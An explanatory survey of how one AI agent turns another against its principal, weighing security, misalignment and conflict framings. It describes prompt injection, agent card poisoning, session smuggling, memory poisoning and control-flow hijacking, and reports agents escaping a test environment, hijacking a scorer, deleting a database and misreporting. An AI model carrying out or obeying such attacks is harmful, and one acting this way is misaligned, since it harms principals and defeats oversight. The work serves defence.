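# When one AI agent turns another against its principal: misalignment, conflict or security failure?

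## Agents, principals and the three labels

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Both terms come from principal-agent theory in economics, which studies delegation between parties with different interests and different information. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the theory by Meckling and Jensen in 1976 and by Holmström in 1979. An estate agent, for example, sells a client's house, knows the market better than the client does, and may want a quicker sale than the client would choose.

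The term "agent" is loosely defined for software. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for a charity called the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve it for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but they concede that it is not always clear which systems qualify.

A third-party agent is any AI agent that does not act for the principal in question. A shop's sales agent is a third-party agent to the shopper, as the shopper's agent is to the shop. Sometimes one agent gets another to act against the party it serves. For example, a buyer's agent might overpay because of something the seller's agent sent it. The buyer's agent is then a turned agent. Some people who study AI risk treat this as a security failure, others as misalignment between the agent and its principal, and others as a conflict between agents.

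### Where agents of different principals meet

Most research on agents has assumed a user, a set of tools and one shared goal. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that products no longer fit this description. They add a counterparty, someone the agent talks to in a separate channel and whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Pine AI, where Li works, offers an agent that negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone. Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability.

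A shopper's agent may still deal with a human at a business, but businesses have agents too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) expect the larger change to come when agents represent both sides and deal with each other directly. Their paper, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study such trade. Google has already launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, and AP2, a payments protocol it developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Retailers are split over how much access to give shoppers' agents, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

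In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in trades of real belongings. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled on the office messaging system without checking back with anyone. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. This was a friendly market of colleagues with $100 each to spend, and Anthropic warned that agents would face very different incentives in trade among corporations.

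Agents also interact, less visibly, through code repositories, the shared stores where programmers keep a project's files. On a public project, anyone can propose a change or report a fault. Some maintainers have an agent read these submissions first, so a person or agent that writes one can send text to the maintainers' agent.

### A sale with four outcomes

In this example, a company wants to buy a software licence that is worth 100 to it and costs the seller 40 to provide. The seller also offers a premium product, priced at 120, that costs 90 to make. It too is worth 100 to this buyer, which has no use for the extra features. Both companies leave the bargaining to their agents. Each payoff below is value minus price for the buyer, and price minus cost for the seller.

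| Outcome | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Licence at 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Licence at 95 | 100 − 95 = 5 | 95 − 40 = 55 |
| Premium product at 120 | 100 − 120 = −20 | 120 − 90 = 30 |

The buyer wants the licence at 60 and has told its agent so. The seller's agent sends a message, and the buyer's agent takes one of the last two deals.

Those two deals hurt the buyer differently. If the buyer pays 95 for the licence, it still comes out 5 ahead, and the 35 it loses compared with paying 60 goes to the seller. The two companies together gain 60, the same as at the lower price. The premium product leaves the buyer worse off than if it had bought nothing, and cuts the joint gain to 10. The seller prefers either deal to the licence at 60, but it earns the most from the licence at 95.

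A bad price alone does not prove that anyone turned an agent. In one run of Anthropic's market, an agent on the company's stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold a broken folding bicycle for $65. In another run, an agent on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The second agent only bargained worse. The licence sale includes the further assumption that the buyer's agent would have bought the licence at 60 without the message.

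### Commands and persuasion

Such a message might contain a prompt injection or manipulation. A prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the seller's agent could include in its offer a line that looks like an order from the buyer's head office to approve the premium product. Manipulation changes what an agent does through false or slanted information or pressure, without a disguised command. For example, the seller's agent could falsely claim that the ordinary licence will stop working next month. Researchers at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction in their catalogue of traps for agents. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes one class that hides instructions in web pages and another that uses emotive or authoritative-sounding content to distort an agent's reasoning.

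Bansal and colleagues tested both kinds side by side. In their simulated market, businesses used fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or one of two prompt injections, and the researchers counted the payments each tactic brought in. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the manipulating business, and the softer tactics drew extra payments too. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are dated, but the design still shows that one message can contain both a command and a lie, as real messages may. The stronger injection posed as an emergency override and also claimed that health inspectors had closed a rival restaurant.

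Huang and colleagues propose a test for manipulation that does not depend on whether the message is true. The test compares the agent's actual decision, *d*, with *d\**, the choice supported by the material its principal has authorised it to use. The agent passes only if *d* = *d\**. In the licence sale, *d\** is the licence at 60. If the seller's agent truthfully mentions that a competitor has just bought the premium product, and this leads the buyer's agent to choose differently, the buyer's agent fails, just as it would if the remark were false. In the trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and urgency cues, although it had access to the users' liquidity constraints.

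Pressure is harder to classify. Li and Shi give the example of a woman selling a used car, who tells her agent that she would accept no less than $12,000 and that it must not reveal this. A would-be buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller seems pretty motivated. The exchange contains no planted command and possibly no lie. Li and Shi also note that failures under social pressure vary in degree, from giving a revealing hint to giving in completely, whereas tests for prompt injection usually record only whether the attack worked.

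### Who wrote the message

An agent that sends a harmful message may be its author, or it may be a relay, which passes on an attack someone else wrote and may itself be a victim. Suppose the false head-office order in the seller's offer came from a supplier's product sheet, and the seller's agent copied it along with the technical details. The buyer loses just as much, but the seller's agent didn't write the order, and the seller may not have known about it. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against shopping agents, allows for this by treating the attacker as an outside party, separate from the seller whose reviews and product data may carry the planted text.

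Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, documented a real case of a relay in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. An outsider's text could lead a public-facing agent there to trigger a second agent with greater privileges. Both agents worked for the project's own maintainers, so the relay was not a third-party agent. The chain can also extend beyond two agents. Hammond and colleagues compare the danger to computer worms and cite early evidence that similar attacks spread through networks of agents.

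The agents that do the manipulating also differ, mainly in how much their principals were involved. A seller might order its agent to deceive, but nobody gave that order in *Toolflation* (2026). Sellers' agents rewrote the descriptions of their own tools over many rounds, and buyers' agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The prompt for the sellers' agents mentioned neither rivals nor honesty, but the descriptions still accumulated claims that the tools' output did not support.

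Hammond and colleagues got an agent to write an outright injection, again without asking for one. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 made-up documents that mentioned how such attacks work, then told it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and it obtained a mark of 1,000 on a scale that stopped at 10. It never tried when told that the scorer was human. The rate is low, and the training had made the idea available to the model, but no person wrote those particular attacks.

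### Three labels for one purchase

A security failure occurs when an adversary gets a system to do something the adversary has no authority to make it do. The seller has no authority over what the buyer's agent buys, yet the message from the seller's side determined the purchase. Hammond and colleagues describe agents as "vulnerable extensions of their principals" that give attackers a new target.

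Principal misalignment is a difference between what an agent aims at and what its principal wants. The buyer wanted the licence at 60, but its agent pursued a different deal and spent the buyer's money on it.

Inter-agent conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. This is close to the one-line definition in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*. The full report formally defines it as an outcome off the Pareto frontier, where someone could still gain without making anyone else worse off. The two agents in the sale serve companies that want different prices. They could have made a deal at 60 that left both companies better off, but they did not.

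All three descriptions seem to fit at first, and the literature classifies such cases in different ways. Hammond and colleagues list conflict as one way groups of agents fail, treat security as a risk factor that can lead to such failures, and leave the alignment of a single agent outside their scope. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model principals who each delegate their choices to an agent, and sort the failures by relationship. There is a control problem when an agent does not act on its own principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem when agents work badly together. Either can come from the wrong aims or from a lack of ability. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives, while Huang and colleagues see a lack of loyalty that the usual alignment training does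 not address.

The label affects who tests for the failure, who has to repair it and who bears the loss. After Lisichkin's disclosure, the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, classed the case as an AI incident that had already caused harm. Google fixed the flaws, but its reward panel paid Lisichkin nothing, reasoning that a human maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change.

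## How one AI agent gets another to act against its principal

A third-party agent usually cannot change another agent's code or model. It can only send text, and the effect depends on how the other agent interprets that text. In the licence sale, the buyer's agent might read a message from the seller's agent as an order from its own head office, or as a fact about the market. It might save the message and consult it weeks later as company policy. It might also pass the message to a colleague with authority to pay, who might act on it because the request came from inside the company.

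### Text from outside becomes a command

Nearly all current agents run on large language models, which receive the principal's instructions as text, along with everything else they read. Such a model cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from hostile input, according to *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A successful injection gives the agent another order, which it treats as coming from someone entitled to give it, without changing the principal's wishes or the facts of the deal.

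A malicious agent's instructions can reach another agent before the two have exchanged any messages. Under A2A, Google's protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. A host agent reads these cards to decide which agent should get a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a simulated hotel booking in which a malicious agent puts instructions in its card and the host's model reads them while planning. The host may then send the user's private data to an address the attacker controls, according to a summary in Semiconductor Engineering.

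A longer exchange gives a malicious agent more chances to manipulate another agent. In October 2025, Unit 42 published two demonstrations of what it calls agent session smuggling. A user's financial assistant asked a research assistant, which the attacker controlled, for a briefing on AI market news. A2A sessions keep a record of the conversation, so the research assistant could send several more messages before it delivered the briefing.

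In one demonstration, those messages were harmless-looking follow-up questions, and in answering them the financial assistant revealed its system instructions, the details of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the messages contained hidden instructions, and the assistant bought 10 shares that its user had not asked for. In an ordinary chat product, the user would have seen only the news briefing at the end.

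Unit 42 had seen no real attack of this kind, and it gave no success rate. For the share purchase, it also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the assistant had. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. The attack relied on the financial assistant's trust in an agent it was working with, and any protocol that keeps a conversation's history would allow the same attack.

Injections in code repositories, however, have already done damage. Microsoft (2026) observed attempts in public repositories that use AI tools from several vendors. In February 2026, attackers planted instructions in the title of an issue, a fault report that anyone can file, on the coding tool Cline's project. The agent that sorted the issues read the title, and the attackers stole a token for publishing the software. They used it to release an unauthorised version, according to Tenki, a company that sells a code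 reviewer. The release installed only a harmless AI agent and was available for less than eight hours.

An agent can be turned against its user even while it is doing security work. In AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026), researchers did this to popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI during defensive security tasks.

### False information misleads a faithful agent

An agent can also go wrong while doing exactly what its principal asked. Suppose the seller's agent falsely claims that 95 is the lowest price its company will accept for the licence. If the buyer's agent believes this, it sees a choice between gaining 5 by buying and gaining 0 by not buying, so it buys. Its aim has not changed and its arithmetic is right, but it is wrong about its options.

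The seller's agent cannot use the same lie to get the buyer's agent to pay 120 for the premium product, because that product is worth 100 to the buyer whatever the licence costs. It would have to convince the buyer's agent that the premium product was worth more than 120. An injected command can work without this deception, because an agent that obeys it may never compare the product's value with its price.

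Agent cards can contain false claims as well as commands. A researcher at the security company LevelBlue instructed a host agent to use the cards to choose the most suitable agent for each task. The researcher also created a rogue agent whose card was written to get it chosen every time, so that it would receive the user's sensitive data. A host that picks the rogue agent is following its instructions. The rogue agent can also return false results, which the host or the user will then act on.

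OpenAI gives a more everyday example in its guidance on designing agents to resist prompt injection. A company lets a support worker hand out refunds and gift cards, and a customer claims that a refund never went through. The worker in OpenAI's example is human, and the problem is older than AI, since the company has to trust a worker whom customers may want to mislead. A customer's agent could send the same claim to a company's support agent. The message need not contain anything like an order, so a filter that looks for hidden commands might find nothing. The fake credentials and invented reviews in Microsoft's simulated market worked the same way.

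### A changed memory outlasts the conversation

Many agents keep notes between sessions to remember a user's preferences or pick up an old task. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider can exploit these notes. The attacker can control content the agent reads, such as web pages, emails or tool output, but cannot write to the memory directly, alter the principal's messages or see the model's prompts and weights.

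The agent condenses what it has read into short claims and stores them, then retrieves the ones that fit a new request in a later session. In the process, it can lose track of where a claim came from. For example, a web page might state that a product has been approved. The claim is accurate as a report of the page, but it causes harm when the agent treats it as its principal's own policy, which researchers call authority laundering.

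For example, the seller's agent could mention in an email in May that the premium product is the buyer's approved standard. The buyer's agent saves this in its notes with other details. In July, an employee asks the buyer's agent to renew the licence, and it finds a note that the company has approved the premium product. By then the seller's agent has left the conversation, and it may have no part in the purchase.

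Li and colleagues formalise the problem with five levels, from the least binding to the most: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each stored claim has a kind κ, which is the level it asserts, and an authority α, which is the highest level its source can establish. The claim should count only at the lower of the two:

λ = min(κ, α)

The sentence about the approved product is worded as a permission, but the agent should treat it only as a description because it comes from an outsider's email. The agent may therefore tell the employee what the seller wrote, but should not buy the product because of it. An attack succeeds if a later answer or action relies on the claim as a preference, policy or permission, when nobody entitled to express one has done so.

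The researchers scored 2,999 attack cases from a benchmark of poisoned memories. Without a defence, the planted claim worked in 10.9% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, 26.7% with GPT-5.6-terra and 41.1% with Qwen3.8-Flash. An attack counted as a success if the model's answer endorsed the claim or acted on it, so not every success would have cost a principal money.

When the researchers enforced the rule above, the rate fell below 3% for all three models. A stricter defence blocked about as many attacks, but it left the agents able to recall less than 10% of what users had explicitly asked them to remember. Discarding suspect memories therefore also discards information users want, because the same sentence can be useful for one purpose and dangerous for another.

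The attacker can also be a user who shares the agent's memory. Li and colleagues tested an existing attack on an agent that answers several users' questions about patient records. One user asks ordinary-looking questions that plant faulty reasoning in the shared memory, so that another user's query about one patient retrieves a different patient's records.

Lasting effects have also turned up in a commercial product. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a flaw in ChatGPT that the security company Radware discovered. Hidden commands could leak a user's data, persist and spread. OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025.

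An outsider can also use an injection to change an agent's current goals and, through them, its plans and choice of tools, as Hossain, Hossain and Ansari note in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers. The effects may appear only after many intermediate steps.

Agents on long tasks sometimes condense their history into a note and continue from it, which makes the note a natural target. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a simulated attack by OpenAI in which a fake note led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script, the file that assembles a piece of software. The agent presumably mistook the note for a record of its own work.

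### A weaker agent sets a stronger one in motion

Companies often divide work among several agents with different rights. One agent may read web pages and another may run code, while an orchestrator agent decides which of them acts next. An attacker who can reach only the reading agent may still get the code-running agent to act by going through the orchestrator. In 1988, Norm Hardy described this kind of problem as the "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

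In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for teams of agents. They call their technique control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next and what that agent does.

The attack starts when a user asks the team to open a file or a web page. The attacker has written the content to look like an error report, with a false claim that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The reading agent passes the error on to the orchestrator, as it should. The orchestrator's job includes working around errors, so it tells the code-running agent to run the file. The program inside then gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

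A run of the team is a sequence of actions, A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′), in which agent Aₙ processes the hostile document d′. The attack succeeds if the actions that follow are the ones the attacker chose.

Triedman and colleagues tested five arrangements of agents with up to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They varied the fake error and the wording of the user's request, and ran each combination 10 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the team of agents would have run the malicious program, averaged across models. It compares attacks through a web page with three older prompt injections and with direct requests from the user for the malicious action.

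| Arrangement of agents | Control-flow hijacking | Older prompt injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The results behind these averages range from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen's fixed order. An agent's own caution helped little, and GPT-4o is the clearest example. It never carried out a direct request to run malicious code, and explicitly refused 72% of the time. But in the hijacked teams, it ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of cases, depending on the arrangement.

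One agent's refusal did not always stop the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program, with a warning not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded.

Much of what Triedman and colleagues call hijacking would count as prompt injection in the sense used here, because the fake error report also contains instructions. It would be a more effective kind than the three older templates. They treat hijacking as different in kind from prompt injection, but the distinction is less sharp than the table suggests. Hijacking is distinct in how the hostile request reaches the powerful agent, which receives it as a status report from a fellow agent that has accurately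 reported what it read.

The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. But the same arrangement of agents is still in use, and people keep finding ways to exploit it. In Unit 42's study of Amazon's Bedrock service, a supervisor agent forwarded a chat user's text to a specialist agent, which opened a fraudulent refund ticket. The researchers had left Amazon's built-in filter off, and when they switched it on, it stopped all their attacks. In October 2026, the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin showed chains in which a trusted agent relays a planted command as ordinary work, as Antipov reported in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (2026). The receiving component may check such a request less strictly than one from outside.

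### The chain of trust in Google's repository

The repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) had this kind of weakness in real use. The maintainers trusted their collaborators, people with special rights on the project. One of the maintainers' agents read text from anyone and posted comments from a collaborator's account.

One agent's job was to sort incoming pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. It could only read them, label them and comment on them. A second, more powerful agent started work whenever a trusted person called it in a comment. A stranger could not call the second agent directly, but could submit a pull request with text that led the sorting agent to call it, and the system would register the call as a comment from a collaborator.

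Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the set-up, using his own accounts. The sorting agent ignored his first attempts, apparently because it was following the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once the request looked like part of the normal contribution process. It then called the second agent, which carried out the outsider's request.

Lisichkin reported this chain on 2 June 2026. Within days, Google had added two new agents to the repository. He found a similar chain between them and reported it on 5 June.

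| | Chain reported on 2 June | Chain reported on 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who could write to the first agent | Anyone who opened a pull request | Anyone who opened an issue or a pull request |
| Whose account the first agent used | A collaborator's account, set up for the agent | The same account |
| What the second agent was for | Reviewing code and answering maintainers' requests | Writing a fix for an issue and proposing it as a pull request |
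| What an attacker could gain | Power to edit other people's comments, approve changes and dismiss reviews | The account's long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud project |
| What still needed a human | A maintainer had to merge the malicious change | Google's staff had to import and review the code |

Together, the powers in the earlier chain would have let an attacker forge a pull request's review history, even though the second agent's token did not allow it to add code to the project. A malicious pull request could appear to have a human's request for an automated check, followed by the agent's approval. A maintainer who trusted that record might have merged the change.

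The later chain exposed more valuable secrets, but it is unclear how much an attacker could have done with them. Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token allowed changes to the main code. Google confirmed that the key gave access to some of its AI services, on a project it used only for managing GitHub. Google told Lisichkin on 9 July that it had hardened the repository against the earlier attack, and on 21 July that it had fixed the later one.

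Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The weakness was in production, but he demonstrated the attacks himself and reported no malicious merge or real theft. But another researcher had already got the sorting agent to print a harmless marker, and Lisichkin gave Google a log of injection attempts by other people.

In his tests, a person wrote the hostile text, and the relay agent served the same project as the agent it triggered. Common ownership, often assumed to reduce the danger, was no safeguard in Google's repository, because one agent took in text from outside and the other trusted its account. Unit 42 had judged a different attack, session smuggling, to be less of a risk when one administrator controls all the agents, and named systems built with ADK as an example.

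### When the attacker is itself an agent

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for weak spots in their automation. The security company StepSecurity reported that the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, but this does not establish how much a person was steering it. The bot ran its own code on several projects' systems and stole credentials, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

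Most of its methods exploited badly configured automation and did not involve fooling another agent. On 28 February, though, it tried to inject instructions into a workflow that used Claude. Claude recognised the attempt and refused, according to Tenki, and Orca Security's timeline also lists the attack as a failure. Pillar Security, where Lisichkin works, describes another part of the campaign in which a developer's own AI assistant followed a plain-language prompt and did the attacker's work.

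By the autumn of 2026, the general press was covering agents that hacked without supervision, as in PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). The best-known victims were websites and servers. In July, agents from an OpenAI security test escaped their closed environment and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about four and a half days. Townsend reported in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) that OpenAI's agents also made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and fought its moderator. In these cases, the attacking agents did not turn anyone else's agent against its principal.

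GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, turned other agents against their principals in a simulation that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. It sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. GPT-Red did not choose to attack, since OpenAI set it this task, but it found a type of prompt injection that OpenAI considered new. The injection gets an agent to carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into its own output.

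In one example, an agent replied to an email and quoted the full original message, including the injection. If the recipient's agent read the reply, it could copy the injection again. In another example, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The targets were GPT-5.5 and research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI now uses GPT-Red in training, and that its later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injections.

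These results show that an AI attacker can produce text that gets an agent to pass it on, but they do not yet show a worm spreading from agent to agent. According to Cross, OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation, and each of its published examples shows one agent copying the injection but no second agent picking it up.

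## The case for filing it as a security failure

People who work in computer security classify attacks like these by looking for an adversary, a boundary the adversary should not be able to cross, and an effect that nobody with authority approved. In the licence sale, the adversary is on the seller's side, the boundary surrounds the buyer's purchasing decisions, and the effect is a payment of 120 for a product the buyer did not want.

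Security researchers record such assumptions in a threat model. The model specifies who the adversary is, what it wants, what it can access and what the system trusts (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Agentic Security*). An adversary may be able to write to an agent's memory, publish pages the agent will retrieve, control a tool it uses or send it messages.

This description does not include the aims of the buyer's agent. The threat model would be the same whether the agent tried hard to serve the buyer and misread one line or had no settled aim at all. A bank that pays out on a forged order can call the loss fraud without investigating whether its clerk was loyal. Attackers also do not need to know much about the agent. In the research that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, most attacks worked even when the attacker could only send inputs and observe outputs.

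Hossain and colleagues also locate the fault outside the agent's values. They attribute agents' insecurity to weak isolation between components, which lets a weakness in one spread to the others. Much of the view's appeal is that this diagnosis suggests an engineering repair. Investigators can see from a log who sent a message and what the agent did next, but they would find it much harder to establish what a model was aiming at.

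### Harm to an agent and harm from it

In a footnote to their report, Hammond and colleagues define safety as preventing harm from an entity and security as preventing harm to it. If a car hits a wall because its brakes wore out, that is a safety failure. If it crashes because a vandal cut the brake line, a security failure has caused the safety failure.

Like the car with the cut brake line, a turned agent belongs under both headings. The seller's message corrupts the buyer's agent, which then harms the buyer. Hammond and colleagues add that they typically care about harm to a system to the extent that it leads to harm from that system, as it does in the sale. The argument for putting security first is that the attack came before the harm, and without the attack the agent would have bought the licence at 60.

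A security approach also means planning for the worst case. Suppose the buyer's agent handles 999 out of 1,000 supplier messages correctly. That may be good enough if the errors are random, but an adversary can search for a message that the agent mishandles and keep sending it.

Calling something a security failure does not settle what went wrong between the agents. According to another footnote in the report, security failures can lead to miscoordination between agents with the same goal, or to collusion, as well as to conflict between agents with different goals. In Google's repository, for example, the relay and the agent it triggered worked for the same maintainers.

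The report deals with turned agents most directly in "Vulnerable AI Agents", one of six entries under multi-agent security. When an agent acts for a person or organisation, an outsider can attack the agent instead of the principal, to extract private information about the principal or manipulate the agent into actions the principal would not want. The entry also covers attacks on agents that oversee other agents, attempts to thwart cooperation, and leaks that could help agents collude.

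The film-review experiment is an example, with the scorer as the turned agent. When the researchers told the reviewing model to get the lowest possible score, it adapted its trick and got −1,000, although its training included no examples of pushing a score down.

The word "undesirable" makes the description depend on what the principal wants. A security team can ignore what the buyer's agent values, but it can't tell an attack from an ordinary purchase without knowing what the buyer authorised. Most software records this in permissions, but a plain-language instruction, such as to buy the licence at 60, is much vaguer.

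### How Microsoft, OWASP and NIST classify it

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their faults, published the first version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. It defines a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and gives the example of a failure that lets an attacker alter the system's intent. It defines safety failures as those that affect the responsible implementation of AI, typically harming users or society. Bryan, Severi and colleagues therefore distinguish security from safety by what the system has lost, whereas Hammond and colleagues distinguish them by the direction of the harm.

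The taxonomy includes "Agent misalignment" as an effect, meaning that an agent pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want, whether because of poor data or a deliberate attack. Bryan and colleagues list it as a potential effect of all six of their new security failures, among them "Agent compromise" and "Agent impersonation". Another effect, "Agent action abuse", covers cases where the attacker adds a new intent but the agent keeps its original one. One of the better arguments for the security view is that if an attack can cause misalignment, both labels can apply to the same incident, and someone who files by cause will choose security.

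The second version came out in June 2026, after a year of tests on deployed systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, three of which bear closely on turned agents:

- "Goal Hijacking": hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal "without fully compromising the underlying agent".
- "Inter-Agent Trust Escalation": a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and the orchestrator does not check.
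- "Session Context Contamination": an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning, without setting off safety controls at any step.

Microsoft added goal hijacking because the first version did not sufficiently separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the attacker's aim of redirecting the agent's goal.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software risks, published its current list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes it as a list of security risks, so everything on it counts as a security matter.

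"Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01) is the closest match for a turned agent. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes it as an agent being "steered toward someone else's objectives", and says attackers hide new goals in places that include other agents' output. His example is a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails a hidden instruction to a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker.

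"Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) mostly concerns spoofed, altered or replayed messages. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker clones an agent's descriptor and registers a fake peer, which then receives the other agents' coordination messages. A seller's agent that lies under its own name, as in the licence sale, isn't spoofing anyone. But Sotiropoulos also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", meaning checks on what a message means, so the entry might extend to such lies.

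Neither Microsoft nor OWASP has classified the licence sale, but their definitions suggest where variants of it would go.

| What the seller's agent does | Microsoft's category | OWASP's category |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a false head-office order in its offer | Cross domain prompt injection, and Goal Hijacking | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| Poses as the buyer's own approvals agent | Agent impersonation | ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
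| Gets a false company policy into the buyer's agent's notes | Memory poisoning | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning |
| Lies about the licence under its own name | Session Context Contamination, if the lie biases later steps | No clear match |
| Refuses to sell below 95 | None | None |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a broader taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It includes indirect prompt injection, which reaches a model through outside content, and the security of AI agents. According to the OECD, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process. None of these criteria describes the aims of the system under attack.

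More recently, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on how to secure agents, which it said "may be susceptible to hijacking", as MeriTalk reported. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) groups the new risks into attacks that use hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", for example by pursuing misaligned objectives.

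The notice gives the security view only limited support, because it classes agents that nobody attacked as a security matter along with agents that were turned. If both count as security failures, readers can't tell from the label whether there was an adversary.

The agreement between the three bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each set out to list security risks or came to the subject from security testing, and they share experts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists Vassilev of NIST and Bryan of Microsoft as members of the expert board that reviewed it.

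### Hijacked agents and rogue agents

OWASP's last entry, "Rogue Agents" (ASI10), is the hardest to classify as a security failure. At the launch, Sotiropoulos and colleagues described it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which suggests an agent that goes wrong by itself. Their example involved no attacker. By Sotiropoulos's account, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

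But Sotiropoulos's slides define a rogue agent as one that becomes "misaligned or compromised", and list repeated injections as one possible cause. An injection can therefore produce a hijacked agent under ASI01 or, if repeated often enough, a rogue one under ASI10. In a lesson, the security company Snyk proposes separating the entries by time, so that ASI10 covers the loss of control after an agent has begun to drift and other entries cover the intrusion that caused the drift.

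That works when the drift is obvious. But suppose the seller's agent planted a false purchasing policy in the buyer's agent's notes in May and nobody has attacked the agent since. The buyer's agent orders the premium product in July and October, then recommends it to another department in November. Every step follows from the planted note, so it is hard to say when the agent stopped being hijacked and became rogue. Its behaviour might not show this either, because a rogue agent's individual actions may look legitimate, as SC Media noted in its account of the OWASP list.

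Microsoft's taxonomy has a similar problem. In one of its scenarios, a manager consults an agent about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee without asking. In another, a database agent running out of space deletes all existing entries to make room for new ones. Neither scenario has an attacker, yet Bryan and colleagues file the dismissal under security, as "Excessive agency", and the deletion under safety.

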